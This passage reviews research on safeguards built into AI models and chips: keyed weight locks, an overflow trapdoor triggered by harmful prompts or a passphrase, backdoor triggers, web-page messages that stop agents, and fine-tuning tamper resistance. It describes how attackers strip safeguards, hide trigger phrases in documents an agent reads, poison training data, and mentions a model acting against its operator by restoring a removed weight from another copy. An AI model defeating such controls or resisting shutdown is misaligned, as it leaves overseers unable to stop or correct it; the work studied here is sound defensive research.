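Earlier locks often failed when the owner fine-tuned the model for a new task, because fine-tuning changed weights throughout the network. AdaLoc, a method introduced in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem by changing only the weights in the key, so the owner can deliver an update by sending a new key.

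The key contains the 5 percent of neurons with the largest weights, which is far more than a super weight. In a language model with 8 billion weights, 5 percent would be 400 million weights, or 800 megabytes at 16 bits each. Smaller keys worked for easy tasks but left too few weights to learn harder ones.

Wang and colleagues compared AdaLoc with three earlier locks on an image classifier. They generated the keys on handwritten digits and then adapted the network to pictures in 100 categories, where guessing would score 1 percent.

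| Lock | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| NNSplitter | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| CoreLocker | 87.4% | 76.3% |
| AdaLoc | 88.9% | 1.0% |

The comparison somewhat overstates how well AdaLoc works, because everything the network learned about the new pictures is in the key, so removing the key removes the new training too. A better test is whether an attacker can repair the locked network. Wang and colleagues gave an attacker the complete locked network and up to 20 percent of the training data. Fine-tuning recovered at most 28 percent accuracy on pictures of clothing, 27 percent on a set with ten categories and 6 percent on the set with 100. With the key, accuracy was about 90 percent on all three.

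They did not test other ways of repairing the network, such as adding new weights, and relied instead on an earlier analysis of CoreLocker. An attacker with more data might also do better.

The theory behind the lock is less convincing than the experiments. Removing a share α of the weights from each of L layers, largest first, limits how much the output can still vary:

share of variation left ≤ (1 − α)^L

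With α at 5 percent, a 12-layer network could keep up to 54 percent of its variation and might still be useful. The measured collapse is therefore the main evidence that the lock works. It also occurred in a language classifier, whose accuracy at sorting news articles into four categories fell from 87 to 25 percent. The study included no models that generate text.

AdaLoc can make a model perform worse for authorised users. Three language models scored about 2 to 8 points lower at judging the sentiment of tweets with AdaLoc than with ordinary fine-tuning.

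Unlike deleting a super weight, a lock can disable copies that the owner cannot reach, as long as they were locked before leaving the owner's control. But a copy in use has its key installed, so anyone who steals it gets a working model. AdaLoc assumes that protected hardware keeps the key secret, and does not cover attacks on that hardware. The owner also has no sure way to revoke a key that someone has saved.

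### Tiered Language Models

A developer who wants to publish a model has little use for a lock that disables all of it. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) proposes Tiered Language Models, whose ordinary abilities work for everyone and whose restricted abilities need a key.

This key is a list of pairs of parts to swap, such as an attention head in one layer and a head in another, and contains no weights itself. Applying it rearranges about 5 percent of the model's weights, which changes what the network computes even though the values of the weights stay the same. For example, weights of 2 and 3 multiplied by activations of 1 and 10 give 2 × 1 + 3 × 10 = 32, but swapping the weights gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 23.

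Swapping parts of a finished model would ruin it, so the developer has to train the model from the start to work in both arrangements. Training updates the swappable weights using only the keyed arrangement, and the other weights using both. As a result, the public model comes to depend less on the weights that the key will move.

The developer then trains the swappable weights on the restricted material, again using the keyed arrangement, and tries to minimise:

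total loss = loss on restricted data + β × change in the public model's predictions

A larger β protects the public model more strongly. In the smaller of two test models, the preparation added about 5 percent to the computation needed for initial training when the keyed arrangement was used in one training step out of 20.

El Feghali and colleagues tested models with 180 million and 650 million weights. The smaller model recalled all 400 invented biographies it had learned when the key was applied, and none without it. The larger model learned Spanish in the keyed arrangement, but its Spanish did not improve in the public arrangement. On an instruction-following test, the keyed model's win rate rose from about 50 percent to more than 85 percent, and the public model's fell to about 15 percent.

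The key takes up only 5.9 kilobytes for the smaller model, and El Feghali and colleagues calculate that it would take up 266 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion weights. Even the smaller key is about 48,000 bits long, so there are around 2^48,000 possible keys, far too many to try one by one.

El Feghali and colleagues tested random parts of the correct key, because that number would mean little if an attacker could work out the key piece by piece. The model recalled almost nothing until more than 90 percent of the key was in place. They could identify the swappable weights from their sizes moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.54, but this did not reveal which parts to swap.

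In a third test, an attacker without the key trained the public model on half of the biographies. The model learned that half but could not recall any of the others, even after 100 passes through the data. Models that had never seen the biographies did just as badly.

The test does not show how well the key would protect a dangerous skill, such as advanced virology. Learning some examples of a skill usually helps with the rest, but the biographies are invented, so knowing one person's age and salary does not help predict another's. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of security and did not test more systematic searches for the key.

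A Tiered Language Model comes close to restricting every copy, because the restriction is in the published weights from the beginning. But the same key unlocks all the copies, and it is a file of only a few hundred kilobytes, so it is easy to share. If one authorised user leaks it, the developer cannot lock the copies that other people have already downloaded.

### Stopping a model with an overflow

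Locks control who can use an ability. *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor* (Katz, Alon and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a way to stop a model whenever it receives a harmful request, whoever sends it. The method changes the weights of one attention head so that such a request produces a number too large for the computer to store.

In BF16, any number above about 3.4 × 10³⁸ becomes infinity, which leads to NaN and leaves the model with no valid probabilities for the next token. Depending on the software, the model stops with an error or keeps repeating a meaningless token, such as an exclamation mark.

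The overflow happens when the head multiplies two lists of numbers to calculate an attention score. Katz and colleagues find a direction that is strong in the activations for harmful requests and almost absent for harmless ones, then add very large weights along it. Suppose a harmless request produces activations of 5 and 0 in two channels, and a harmful one produces 5 and 2. A new weight of 10¹⁹ on the second channel adds nothing to the lists for the harmless request, but adds 2 × 10¹⁹ to an entry in each list for the harmful one. Multiplying those two entries gives 4 × 10³⁸, which is too large to store.

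Katz and colleagues built this mechanism, called Self-Destruct, into ten models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They measured how well it told the two kinds of request apart:

score = share of harmful requests stopped − share of harmless requests stopped

Every model scored above 0.97 out of 1. The settings were chosen using prompts from the same test set, so the scores may be a little too high. But on four other collections of attacks, Self-Destruct let through fewer harmful answers than the competing defences in nine of the ten models.

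Fine-tuning the altered models failed from the first step, even on harmless data, because the calculations that adjust the weights produced NaN. To update a model, its owner therefore has to update the original and install Self-Destruct again. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows about the mechanism and can edit the weights can remove it fairly easily.

They also made two models stop when given a passphrase, such as "CRASH THE SYSTEM", rather than a harmful request. With that phrase, one scored 1 and the other 0.97. This is close to a literal off switch, but the weights don't change, so the model would answer the next prompt normally. Anyone who learned the phrase could also stop the model, perhaps by hiding the phrase in a document the model reads.

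A saboteur might not need the phrase. Servers often process several users' requests together, and if the software does not confine the error to one request, a harmful request could interrupt the others. Katz and colleagues processed one request at a time, so their tests could not show whether this happens. They also tested only BF16, and the mechanism may not work in compressed models that store weights as integers.

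### Triggers and locks on the operator's servers

In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors could give operators useful controls. The operator puts a trigger in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's text. One trigger makes the model refuse harmful requests, and another unlocks medical answers for authorised users. A third makes the model identify itself, and a fourth changes its style.

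Each backdoor needed only 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without. The trigger worked every time in 14 of the 16 combinations of four models and four tasks. Both exceptions were in Gemma-2-9B, where the style trigger worked 94 percent of the time and the medical trigger 82 percent. Without the trigger, the special behaviour appeared in at most 4 percent of responses.

The triggers often survived further training on general instructions but could weaken after training on code. The safety trigger was especially fragile in some models. When a trigger weakened, the model usually behaved as if the trigger were absent, so an operator might not notice that a safety switch had stopped working until they needed it.

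Triggers can also interfere with each other. All four worked together with little trouble in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but in Gemma-2-9B the medical trigger became much less reliable when the others were present.

The safety trigger makes a model more cautious without shutting it down. It works only while the operator controls the system prompt, because someone running their own copy can leave the trigger out.

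Another weakness of passwords is that authorised users can share them. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) avoids passwords by having the provider's server check which features a customer may use. The server then attaches adapters, small sets of extra weights, that make the model refuse requests for other features.

At first, combining several adapters made the model answer "Sorry, sorry" to everything. He and colleagues fixed this by limiting the combined adapters' strength to that of the strongest single adapter. The model then refused every request for a locked feature, while its performance on unlocked features fell by at most 7 percent. Fewer than 5 percent of attempts to get around the lock succeeded. This method meets most of the requirements for switching off one feature, but only because customers never hold the weights, so they cannot remove the lock by fine-tuning.

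### Stopping an agent from outside

In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) call a switch internal if it requires access to the model or the software that runs it. They tested external switches, which act only through what the model reads. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, tests whether a message on a web page stops an AI agent that is using the site for a harmful task, such as collecting personal data.

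Some agents refuse the task before they reach the message, so Lee and colleagues leave those out:

success rate = agents that stop on reading the message / agents that have not already refused

If 40 of 100 agents refuse at the start and 30 of the remaining 60 stop when they read the message, the success rate is 50 percent.

The best method, AutoGuard, uses a learned message meant to convince the agent that its task is illegitimate. It succeeded 98 percent of the time in one setup, where Grok-4.3 read images as well as text, but averaged 47 percent over 13 combinations of model and setup. A handwritten command to stop averaged 46 percent, and a legal warning averaged 23 percent. When the agents were instructed to ignore such messages, AutoGuard's average fell to 16 percent.

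Lee and colleagues also tried the messages on harmless agents, using GPT-5.2. The table shows how often each message stopped a harmful task and how often the agent could still finish a harmless one.

| Message | Harmful tasks stopped | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Command to stop | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Computer-optimised string of text | 6.1% | 48.4% |

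All the messages that were good at stopping harmful agents also stopped most harmless ones. A website owner could limit the damage by placing the message only on sensitive pages, such as payment pages. But a saboteur with a website could use the same messages to stop other people's agents.

In practice, the success rates would probably be lower, because Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent that had not already refused saw the message. If only half of the agents visited the page with the message, a 47 percent success rate would stop fewer than a quarter of them.

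An external message can reach a stolen or published model without anyone changing its weights, whereas Self-Destruct and AdaLoc work only if they were built into the copy before it left. But the message is much less dependable, because the agent has to read it and follow it. Self-Destruct makes the calculation itself fail, so it works whether or not the model follows instructions.

### Why not just stop the servers?

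An operator who can edit a model's weights can usually stop the servers instead, without knowing anything about the network. Removing a weight also leaves the hardware running, so if the model is acting against its operator, another running copy might be able to restore the weight.

When a model runs on the operator's own servers, a built-in switch is therefore useful mainly for disabling one ability while keeping the others, as He and colleagues' lock does.

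The case for built-in switches is stronger when someone has stolen the model or the developer has published it, because the developer cannot shut down other people's servers. A locked copy is useless to a thief who can neither find the key nor repair the network. A Tiered Language Model can keep its restricted abilities locked even on computers the developer does not control.

But the developer has to install the lock before a copy of the model gets out, and the lock does not help if the thief also takes the key. It also has to withstand someone with unlimited time to experiment on their own copy, and the tests of AdaLoc and Tiered Language Models covered only a few kinds of attack on small models.

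### The dispute over kill switches in chips

A stolen model still needs chips to run on, so some people have proposed putting the off switch in the chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rejected the idea in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote the piece, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). A Chinese regulator had recently summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips.

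Nvidia argues that kill switches "create single points of failure". Good security uses several layers of protection so that no one weakness can shut down a system, but a kill switch deliberately adds such a weakness. Nvidia's chips also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so a hacker who gained control of the switch could do harm far beyond AI.

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government eventually abandoned it. Nvidia accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone because they are optional and the user controls them.

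Lee and colleagues argue for kill switches because people have few ways to stop an AI system once its safety training fails and it begins to do harm. They note that at a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies made commitments about shutting down dangerous systems. A switch built into chips could stop a stolen model even if the thief had removed every safeguard from its weights. But it would not affect a model running on chips without the switch, and it could interrupt other work on the same chip.

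Nvidia's objection is strongest against a secret switch that one organisation can use remotely on every chip. It applies less to a visible control that the chip's owner operates, but that control would not stop a thief who owns the chips. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions on its products.

Much of the public argument has concerned a milder proposal, the Chip Security Act, which eight members of Congress from both parties introduced in May 2025. The bill aims to stop smuggling to China by requiring chipmakers to verify where exported AI chips are, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Export Compliance Daily (2025) noted that the bill would not require kill switches.

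The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill and says that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only prohibits interpreting the law as requiring them.

One way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

distance in kilometres ≤ 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

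A reply within 0.8 milliseconds means the chip is at most 80 kilometres (about 50 miles) away. Delays can make it seem farther away, but not closer. The Action Fund says software could do this check without hardware changes and without the ability to turn off the chip.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements untested and possibly infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

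*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that negotiators were considering the bill as part of the annual US defence act, with the final text expected in December 2026. The version a House committee passed in March also allows periodic inspections instead of location signals. Rehman objects that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming could move the evidence before they arrive.

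## Safeguards meant to survive changes to the weights

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, only the safeguards in its weights still apply. But anyone with a copy can keep training it. Fine-tuning changes the weights a little at a time to make the new examples more likely, and the effect of the earlier safety training fades if those examples conflict with it.

Unlike Tiered Language Models, which use a key, safeguards without one must make retraining fail, make it require too many resources, or start from a model that never learned the dangerous material.

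### Tamper resistance as a ratio of costs

No safeguard can stop someone who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch, but it can make changing the existing model more expensive. Tamper resistance is the cost of undoing a safeguard compared with the cost of getting the same result from an unprotected model. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, express it as a factor κ:

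cost for the protected model ≥ κ × cost for the unprotected model

They measure both costs in GPU-hours, always for the cheapest method that works, and they count the time an attacker spends on failed attempts.

Suppose retraining a model for some task takes 2 GPU-hours without the safeguard and 50 with it, a ratio of 25. If 25 people share one retrained copy of the protected model, that works out to 2 GPU-hours per person, the same as if the safeguard did not exist. If someone finds another method that takes one GPU-hour on either model, the ratio drops to 1, however well the safeguard resists retraining.

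Many studies count training steps instead of hours. In each step, the training program adjusts the weights once, based on a small batch of examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that people could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. Developers often reported that their safeguards withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps, according to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), but the best result in other researchers' tests was only several hundred.

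### From TAR to TamperBench

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is a method that Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain how it works. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for several steps on harmful examples, then measures how strongly the altered version prefers harmful answers to refusals. Training adjusts the original weights so that the model would still prefer refusals after such an attack. The full objective is:

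total loss = harmfulness after the simulated attack + λ × damage to ordinary behaviour

The second term covers both the model's predictions on harmless text and changes in its activations, and λ sets how much it counts.

TAR trains a model to resist certain attacks, but a real attacker can use others. Also in 2024, Qi and colleagues tested how durable such safeguards are and found that simple changes to the fine-tuning were enough to defeat them. TAR also made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

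Safeguards of this kind had not improved much by February 2026, when Hossain and colleagues published their benchmark. They tested 21 open-weight models, mostly with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, against nine kinds of tampering, and tried 40 settings for most combinations of model and tampering. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted an attempt only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, a model that complied with every request but was too damaged to be of much use could have looked dangerous.

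Every model, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The published TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than that of the same model without TAR, but TAR also reduced accuracy on the general test, before any tampering, from about 45 percent to about 18 percent. Around 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

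Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences, including TAR, into three models with 8 billion weights each. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. TAR lowered the average score under deliberate attack from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, in which only 2 percent of the training examples were harmful. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in a Llama model. Such defences may therefore help a company whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but they offer little protection against someone determined to remove the safeguard.

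### SEAM: making harmful training ruin the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method that arranges the weights so that training on harmful examples also destroys the model's useful abilities. SEAM does not rely on refusal surviving a strong attack.

It works through gradients. A gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful examples and g_u the gradient for useful ones. A small training step on harmful examples changes the loss on useful examples by about:

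−step size × (g_h · g_u)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In a model with two weights, suppose g_h is (1, 0) and g_u is (0.8, 0.6). Then g_h · g_u is 0.8. A step of size 0.1 on harmful examples lowers the harmful loss by 0.1 and the useful loss by 0.08, so the attack doesn't harm the model's useful performance. If g_u were (−0.8, 0.6), the same step would raise the useful loss by 0.08. SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions, as in the second case.

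Its objective has three parts:

L = −log(harmful loss) + α × refusal loss + β × cos(g_h, g_u)

The first part makes harmful answers less likely, so an attacker has to take more steps and therefore does more damage to the model. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps the first from wrecking the model straight away. The third is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01.

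Minimising the cosine exactly would require knowing how each weight affects the gradient for every other weight, which is far too much to compute for billions of weights. SEAM instead moves the weights a tiny distance and compares the gradients before and after:

rate of change ≈ (gradient after − gradient before) / distance

All three parts mattered. Harmful training hardly affected the model's other abilities when the cosine term was removed, and did less damage when the first term was removed. Without the refusal term, the model performed close to chance even before it was attacked.

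#### Results

Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama-2-7B and repeated the main one on four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They ran the standard attack at five strengths, using 1,000 harmful examples and 250 training steps. Other attacks used up to 10,000 examples, and one series of slow attacks ran for up to 50,000 steps.

The table gives averages over 20 trials for protected Llama-2-7B. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score for the model's answers to harmful requests, and ability is average accuracy on four standard tests.

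| Attack | Harmfulness | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| Weakest | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Second | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| Third | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| Fourth | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| Strongest | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The unprotected model became much more harmful under each of these attacks and kept nearly all its ability. After the fourth attack, the protected model wrote strings of common words and punctuation, much as Llama-7B did without its super weight. The longest slow attacks also ended in collapse.

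Legitimate users seemed to lose little. Before any attack, the protected model scored less than one point below the original on ability. After fine-tuning for sentiment, news topics, mathematics and general instructions, it scored within about three points of the unprotected model, and sometimes higher. But when Kuo and colleagues trained their own models with SEAM and TAR, they found that the safeguards generally made the models worse at following ordinary instructions.

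#### Where it weakens

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 percent while its ability stays above 30 percent. They report that none of the attacks in their main series on Llama-2-7B met both conditions, but three results elsewhere in the paper do.

| Test | Harmfulness | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, kinds of harm that SEAM's training left out | 11.7% | 49.7% |
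| Llama 3.1 8B, one attack strength | 12.6% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, one attack strength | 17.5% | 40.4% |

All three scores are far below those of the unprotected models in the same tests. They suggest that SEAM can leave a range of attack strengths that remove refusal without causing collapse, and that this range differs from model to model. Attackers can search for it on as many copies of the model as they like.

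A more basic limit is that SEAM protects only against attacks that involve training the model. Kuo and colleagues found that people could get around both SEAM and TAR without any retraining, and Wang and colleagues found the same for SEAM in their own tests. Neither method removes the harmful knowledge the model learned in pretraining. Further training on more varied refusals made SEAM considerably more resistant, but not fully so.

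TamperBench did not test SEAM, but it did test SDD, a related method that tries to make a model's answers worse when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. On two of the three models, SDD's average score under deliberate attack was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. SEAM uses a different objective and may do better, but researchers outside the original team have not yet published a comparably broad search for fine-tuning attacks that defeat it.

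### Could someone trigger the collapse on purpose?

SEAM adds a way to destroy a model, so a saboteur might try to use it against people who rely on that model. Someone who can rewrite the weights gains little from SEAM, because removing a few critical neurons destroys the model faster. Someone who can only type prompts gains nothing, so SEAM is safer than Self-Destruct in this respect.

The new risk comes from people who supply training data. Suppose a company regularly fine-tunes a SEAM-protected model on conversations with its customers. If enough customers plant harmful examples, the company might ruin its own model without knowing why.

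Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind of sabotage. Wang and colleagues studied collapse only as a protection. In their experiments, ability stayed at about 51 percent even when a fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest were ordinary. Fine-tuning on 2,000 sensitive but harmless requests did no damage either. An accidental collapse therefore seems unlikely, and a saboteur would probably need to supply a large share of the data. However, these experiments used only one model, and nobody searched for a small set of especially damaging examples. A saboteur with access to training data may also find it easier to plant a backdoor, since 250 documents were enough in Souly and colleagues' tests.

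An operator with a clean copy of the model could recover easily, but recovery would be very hard without one. Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed model by training it for 50 passes over 10,000 examples. Its score rose from 24.5 percent to at most 25.8 percent, about half of the original 51.6 percent. An operator who fine-tunes a self-destructing model should therefore keep the previous version and test each new one before using it.

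### Making all retraining expensive

DLR-Lock, which Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple published in May 2026, makes all training more resource-intensive, without trying to tell harmful training from useful training. It exploits the fact that training has to keep most of a model's activations, or recalculate them, to compute the gradients, whereas a model that is only producing text can discard them as soon as the next layer has used them.

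The method replaces the MLP in every transformer layer with a long chain of very narrow layers. Each link in the chain changes the list of activations h slightly:

h_new = h + a × U σ(V × normalised h)

V squeezes the list from d numbers down to r, σ is a nonlinear function, U expands the list back to d numbers, and a is a learned scale. "Low-rank" refers to this narrow middle. In Qwen3-0.6B, d is 1,024 and r is 32, so U and V together hold about 65,500 weights. A chain of 141 links has about as many weights as the original MLP, roughly 9.4 million. But an attacker who trains it has to store activations for all 141 links, which multiplies the memory needed for this part of the model by roughly:

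d / r = 1,024 / 32 = 32

The developer first trains each chain separately to imitate the MLP it replaces. Small errors add up across the layers, so the developer then trains all the chains together until the whole model's predictions match the original's.

#### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

Sakamoto and colleagues assume that the attacker knows exactly how the lock works and has all the published weights. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. They also assume that the attacker lacks the developer's private information, such as the original weights, and has much less computing power than is needed to train or copy a comparable model.

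Assuming that the attacker knows how a safeguard works rules out simpler tricks. With ReLU, for example, a developer can divide one table of weights by 100 and multiply the next by 100. The output stays the same, but training becomes unstable because tiny changes in the first table have huge effects. An attacker who knows the trick can undo it by comparing the sizes of the weights in the two tables and rescaling them.

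#### How much the lock costs an attacker

The locked models learned more slowly than the unlocked ones and usually stopped improving earlier. The table shows how much more training a locked model needed to reach its own best result on Wikipedia text than the unlocked model needed to reach the same result. The researchers trained the last three models from scratch.

| Model | Extra computation, at least | Extra time measured |
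|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.4 times | 109 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.3 times | 189 times |
| Own model, 0.6B | 3.3 times | 62 times |
| Own model, 1.7B | 4.2 times | 48 times |
| Own model, 8B | 3.1 times | 40 times |

The slowdown for a skilled attacker is somewhere between the two columns, because the measured times come from software that nobody had optimised for these chains. With standard optimisation, a training step on the locked Qwen3-0.6B took 5.3 times as long as on the unlocked model, down from 24 times. That would reduce the factor of 109 to about 25.

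The protection also depends on the task. For sorting text by sentiment, locked and unlocked models needed about the same number of training steps, so locking slowed the attacker only by making each step take longer. Sakamoto and colleagues also trained the models on harmful answers and found a similar slowdown, but did not measure whether the models then behaved more harmfully.

In a control experiment, the researchers replaced each MLP with a single wide layer instead of a chain, and the model stopped improving at about the same point. The length of the chain therefore explains the extra memory and much of the extra time, but not the poorer learning, which the researchers attribute to the mismatch between the new parts and the original design.

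An attacker can also undo the lock by training ordinary MLPs to imitate the chains. This took slightly more computation than locking the model had, and about 50 times as much as one ordinary fine-tuning run, and it didn't fully recover the model's quality. If fine-tuning the locked model directly takes 6.4 times the normal computation, an attacker with more than about ten tasks would use less computation by undoing the lock first. Once one person shares an unlocked copy, others can fine-tune it without repeating that work.

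#### What it costs everyone else

Locking lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 73 to 58 percent, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 55.4 to 48.5 percent. Sakamoto and colleagues think a developer would lose less by locking its own model with its original training data and spending more on the process. The team's own models lost at most three points on any test, but they already scored close to chance on the knowledge test, so they could not have fallen far there.

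The locked Qwen3-8B took about 20 percent longer to process a long prompt and almost six times as long to process a single very short one. The lock hinders researchers who want to adapt the model for harmless purposes as much as it hinders attackers. Because it preserves the model's existing behaviour, it also does not prevent harmful answers that the model can already give without retraining.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

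Refusal training and pruning the weights that produce harmful outputs both start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning it by filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens.

A first filter looked for documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In one version, the researchers removed all of these, between 8 and 9 percent of the documents. In another, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

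They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Their largest attack ran for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than in any comparable study that they found. The filtered models still resisted substantially, more than ten times as much as models given safeguards after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training.

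Filtering holds up better because the model never learned the removed facts, so changing a single direction or a small group of neurons cannot restore them. The attacker has to find suitable text and teach the model the subject. But the 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 GPU-hours, and used about 0.06 percent as much text as the original training. A well-funded group could do much more training, and the study does not show how much the protection would withstand.

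Filtered models can also use dangerous information in the prompt or information they find with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

The evidence also covers only biology. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Their models were weaker than leading ones of the same size. Filtering suits dangers that depend on specialised facts. It would probably do less against insults, scams or insecure code, which a model can produce from knowledge it needs for ordinary work.
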